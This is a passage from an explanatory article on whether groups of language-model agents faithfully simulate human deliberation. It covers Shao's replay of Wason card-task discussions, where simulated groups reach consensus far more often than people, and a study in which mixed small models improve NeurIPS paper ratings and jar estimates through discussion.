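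Another experiment helps explain why discussion had so little effect. Each agent received an argument against its current position, either unlabeled or attributed to a source. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% changed sides when the argument was presented as the agent's own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. An agent that gives so much weight to its own earlier statements and so little to anyone else's will tend to behave the same way in a group as it does alone. No people took this test, so it doesn't show how far the agents differ from a real panel in this respect.

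### A puzzle with a right answer

Nobody can say whether the Shin-Kori panel was right, but Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a puzzle with a correct answer. He could therefore check whether simulated groups agreed as often as people did and whether they agreed on the right answer.

The puzzle is the Wason card selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. You have to turn over A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because the rule allows consonants to have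 even numbers.

DeliData, the collection of discussions that also supplied prompts for DeepFakeDeLiBot, contains 500 groups who worked on this puzzle by text chat. Shao used 400 of them to choose his settings and replayed the other 100:

1. He created one agent for each real participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agent did not see the correct answer or anyone else's.
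2. In the main version, he told each agent to reason from that answer and defend it, and repeated the answer at every turn.
3. The agents took turns to send a short message or pass, until they settled on the same answer, everyone passed, or they reached a message limit.
4. Each agent gave a final answer, and the same software scored the agents and the people.

The agents had to start from people's real answers because language models solve this puzzle far more often than people do. Agents solving it themselves would have been correct before the discussion began. Shao ran the model deepseek-v4-flash in an ordinary chat mode and in a reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before replying.

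#### Counting consensus

Shao examined how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer. For the human groups, the rate depended heavily on how he treated people who never posted a message. About one in five human participants posted nothing, compared with 0.2% of agents.

| Human final answers counted | Groups with full consensus |
|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded choice, including silent members | 24% of 100 |
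| Only answers that people actually submitted | 52% of 98 |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 57% of 100 |
| Everyone's last recorded choice, in groups where all members posted | 51% of 45 |

Three people in a group might talk and settle on A and 7, while a fourth chose A and 4 at the start and then left the computer. The rule in the top row counts this group as disagreeing, although nobody argued for A and 4. An agent can't leave like this because the software always prompts it for a final answer, so scoring people and agents with the same code doesn't treat them alike.

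In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the humans reached full consensus 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The 95% confidence interval for the gap from the human rate is 19 to 49 percentage points in chat mode and 30 to 59 in reasoning mode.

Shao chose this as his main comparison after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the comparison with submitted answers gives almost identical gaps of 34 and 44 points, and the one he registered in advance, with all 100 groups, gives larger gaps. The gap also remained when he made every simulated discussion run to the message limit, so ending discussions as soon as the agents agreed did not cause it.

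#### Agreement on wrong answers

The next table divides all 100 groups by whether they agreed and whether they were right. For the human participants, it uses each person's last recorded choice. In the reworded version, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but kept the logic the same, so that the model could not rely on having seen the famous answer.

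| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 1% |

The reasoning groups were equally close to unanimous on both versions of the puzzle, but they were usually right on the original and usually wrong on the reworded one. An organiser who saw only that every agent agreed could not have told whether their answer was right.

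The reworded puzzle may have been harder for reasons other than its lack of a famous answer, since a rule about lanterns and maples is less natural than one about vowels. The result is strong evidence that agreement among these agents doesn't imply accuracy, but no human groups attempted the reworded puzzle, so it doesn't show how people would have done.

Shao also ran a version of the original puzzle in which agents could not see each other's messages. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups still ended in full consensus, all on the right answer. Only 17% of reasoning agents had kept their assigned answer throughout the main experiment, so the model's own ability seems to have overridden the beliefs Shao assigned. Similarly, agents in the sealed monologues reached the same outcome without interacting.

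In chat mode, by contrast, exchanging messages clearly changed the outcome. Full consensus rose from 31% when messages were hidden to 87% when they were visible. Agreement on the right answer rose from 26% to 55%, but agreement on a wrong answer also rose, from 5% to 32%. Whether simulated participants influence one another evidently depends on the model, its settings and the task, so each new simulation needs its own control with the messages hidden.

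Simulated groups don't always agree too much. In a trial in Japan, 20 students in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents changed their opinions less than the students did. This is weak evidence from so few groups, but it suggests that an organiser couldn't correct a simulated consensus by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Models that improved by talking

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of discussion among models. Its design is similar to that of the earlier experiment Navajas led with 5,180 people at a live event, but it uses three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

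In one task, the models reviewed 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024. Human reviewers had selected half of them for oral presentation and rejected the other half. Each model rated a paper from 1 to 10 and gave a short reason. One copy of each model then joined a chat, where the models exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a rating. Afterwards, each model rated the paper again on its own. The researchers repeated this with six groups per paper.

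The groups' agreed ratings were closer to the human decisions than the average of the same three models' separate ratings. The improvement was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the paper's p-values are as small as 10⁻⁸³, but these seem to come from comparing repeated resamples of the same answers, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The direct comparison within each group is more informative and also favours discussion (p = 0.0000003), although the six groups that rated the same paper were not fully independent.

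Discussion also improved the models' estimates of the number of plastic disks in a jar, which they made from a photograph. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion helped too, but less. In forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, combining the groups' answers beat combining the separate forecasts in 31 of 44 cases. The models made these forecasts before the matches, so they could not have remembered the results.

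#### Copies of one model

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of the same model on the jar and 20 of the papers. These groups did no better than the average of their members' separate answers. The copies had as much opportunity to reconsider their answers as the mixed groups did, so this is some evidence that reconsidering alone doesn't explain the mixed groups' gain.

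The evidence that variety matters is stronger for the jar than for the papers. On the 20 papers, the mixed groups' gain was statistically significant (p = 0.023) and the Claude groups' gain was not (p = 0.098), but the study reports no direct test of the difference between them. A larger sample could show a small benefit for the Claude groups too.

Averaging Claude's separate ratings of the papers gave more accurate results than the mixed groups' discussions, and Gemini alone did better than the mixed groups on the jar and the football. The researchers reply that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best at which task. That is true of a new task, but a conference with a record of past decisions could find out by trying each model on a few dozen old papers.

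Human decisions are also an imperfect standard, since NeurIPS committees often disagree. Using only rejected papers and those selected for oral presentation leaves out many borderline cases, so the models might help less with ordinary submissions. Earlier research on discussion between models is mixed. Shao cites 2024 work by Du and colleagues that used debate between models to make their answers more factual, and 2024 work by Smit and colleagues in which agreement did not guarantee a better answer.

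### Better answers and faithful simulations

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies had different aims. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues wanted better answers, while Jang and colleagues and Shao wanted to know whether models behave like people. A group of models can do one without the other. On the original card puzzle, Shao's reasoning groups agreed on the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 11% for the people, so they were much better at the puzzle but simulated the people poorly.

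All 600 of the mixed groups that discussed the NeurIPS papers reached agreement. This is convenient for a conference that wants one rating per paper, but it would be a serious warning for a researcher who wants to know how often human reviewers would agree.

Someone who wants better answers from a simulated discussion should compare its answer with a reference answer, and with methods that take less computation, such as averaging the models' separate answers or using the best model alone. Predicting a human group requires comparing the simulation with real groups. The simulation should match their starting opinions, the number of people who change their minds, the disagreement that remains and the share who stay silent, as well as the final decision. It can match the decision alone by chance or because the model is already biased towards that side.

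Leike's plan needs the second kind of evidence, because questions of value have no agreed reference answer to test a more capable model against. More capable models may not help. Jang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that took part in their discussions, but in Shao's experiment the reasoning mode resembled people less.

Neither study trained a model on recordings of people deliberating, which was the central step of the plan. Both relied on instructions to existing models. A model trained on real discussions might learn to reproduce how people fall silent, hold out against a majority or leave without agreeing. Shao's division of DeliData, with 400 groups for training and 100 for testing, would suit a first attempt. That would still test the model on only one logic puzzle, and a model that learned how strangers argue about cards might be unable to simulate how citizens argue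 about nuclear power.

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to bring out arguments for people to consider, which is close to the scholars' milder proposal. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their opening turns and 4.1 by the end. A list of arguments can be useful even if the wrong share of agents supports each one, because readers can judge the arguments for themselves.

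But a list can also leave out the argument that matters most to a minority, and readers would have no way to notice. Jang and colleagues could not test for this because their surveys recorded opinions but not reasons. Someone could test for it by taking the transcript of a real citizens' panel and counting how many of its arguments also appeared in the simulation. The organisers could report this detection rate separately for arguments that only one or two people made.
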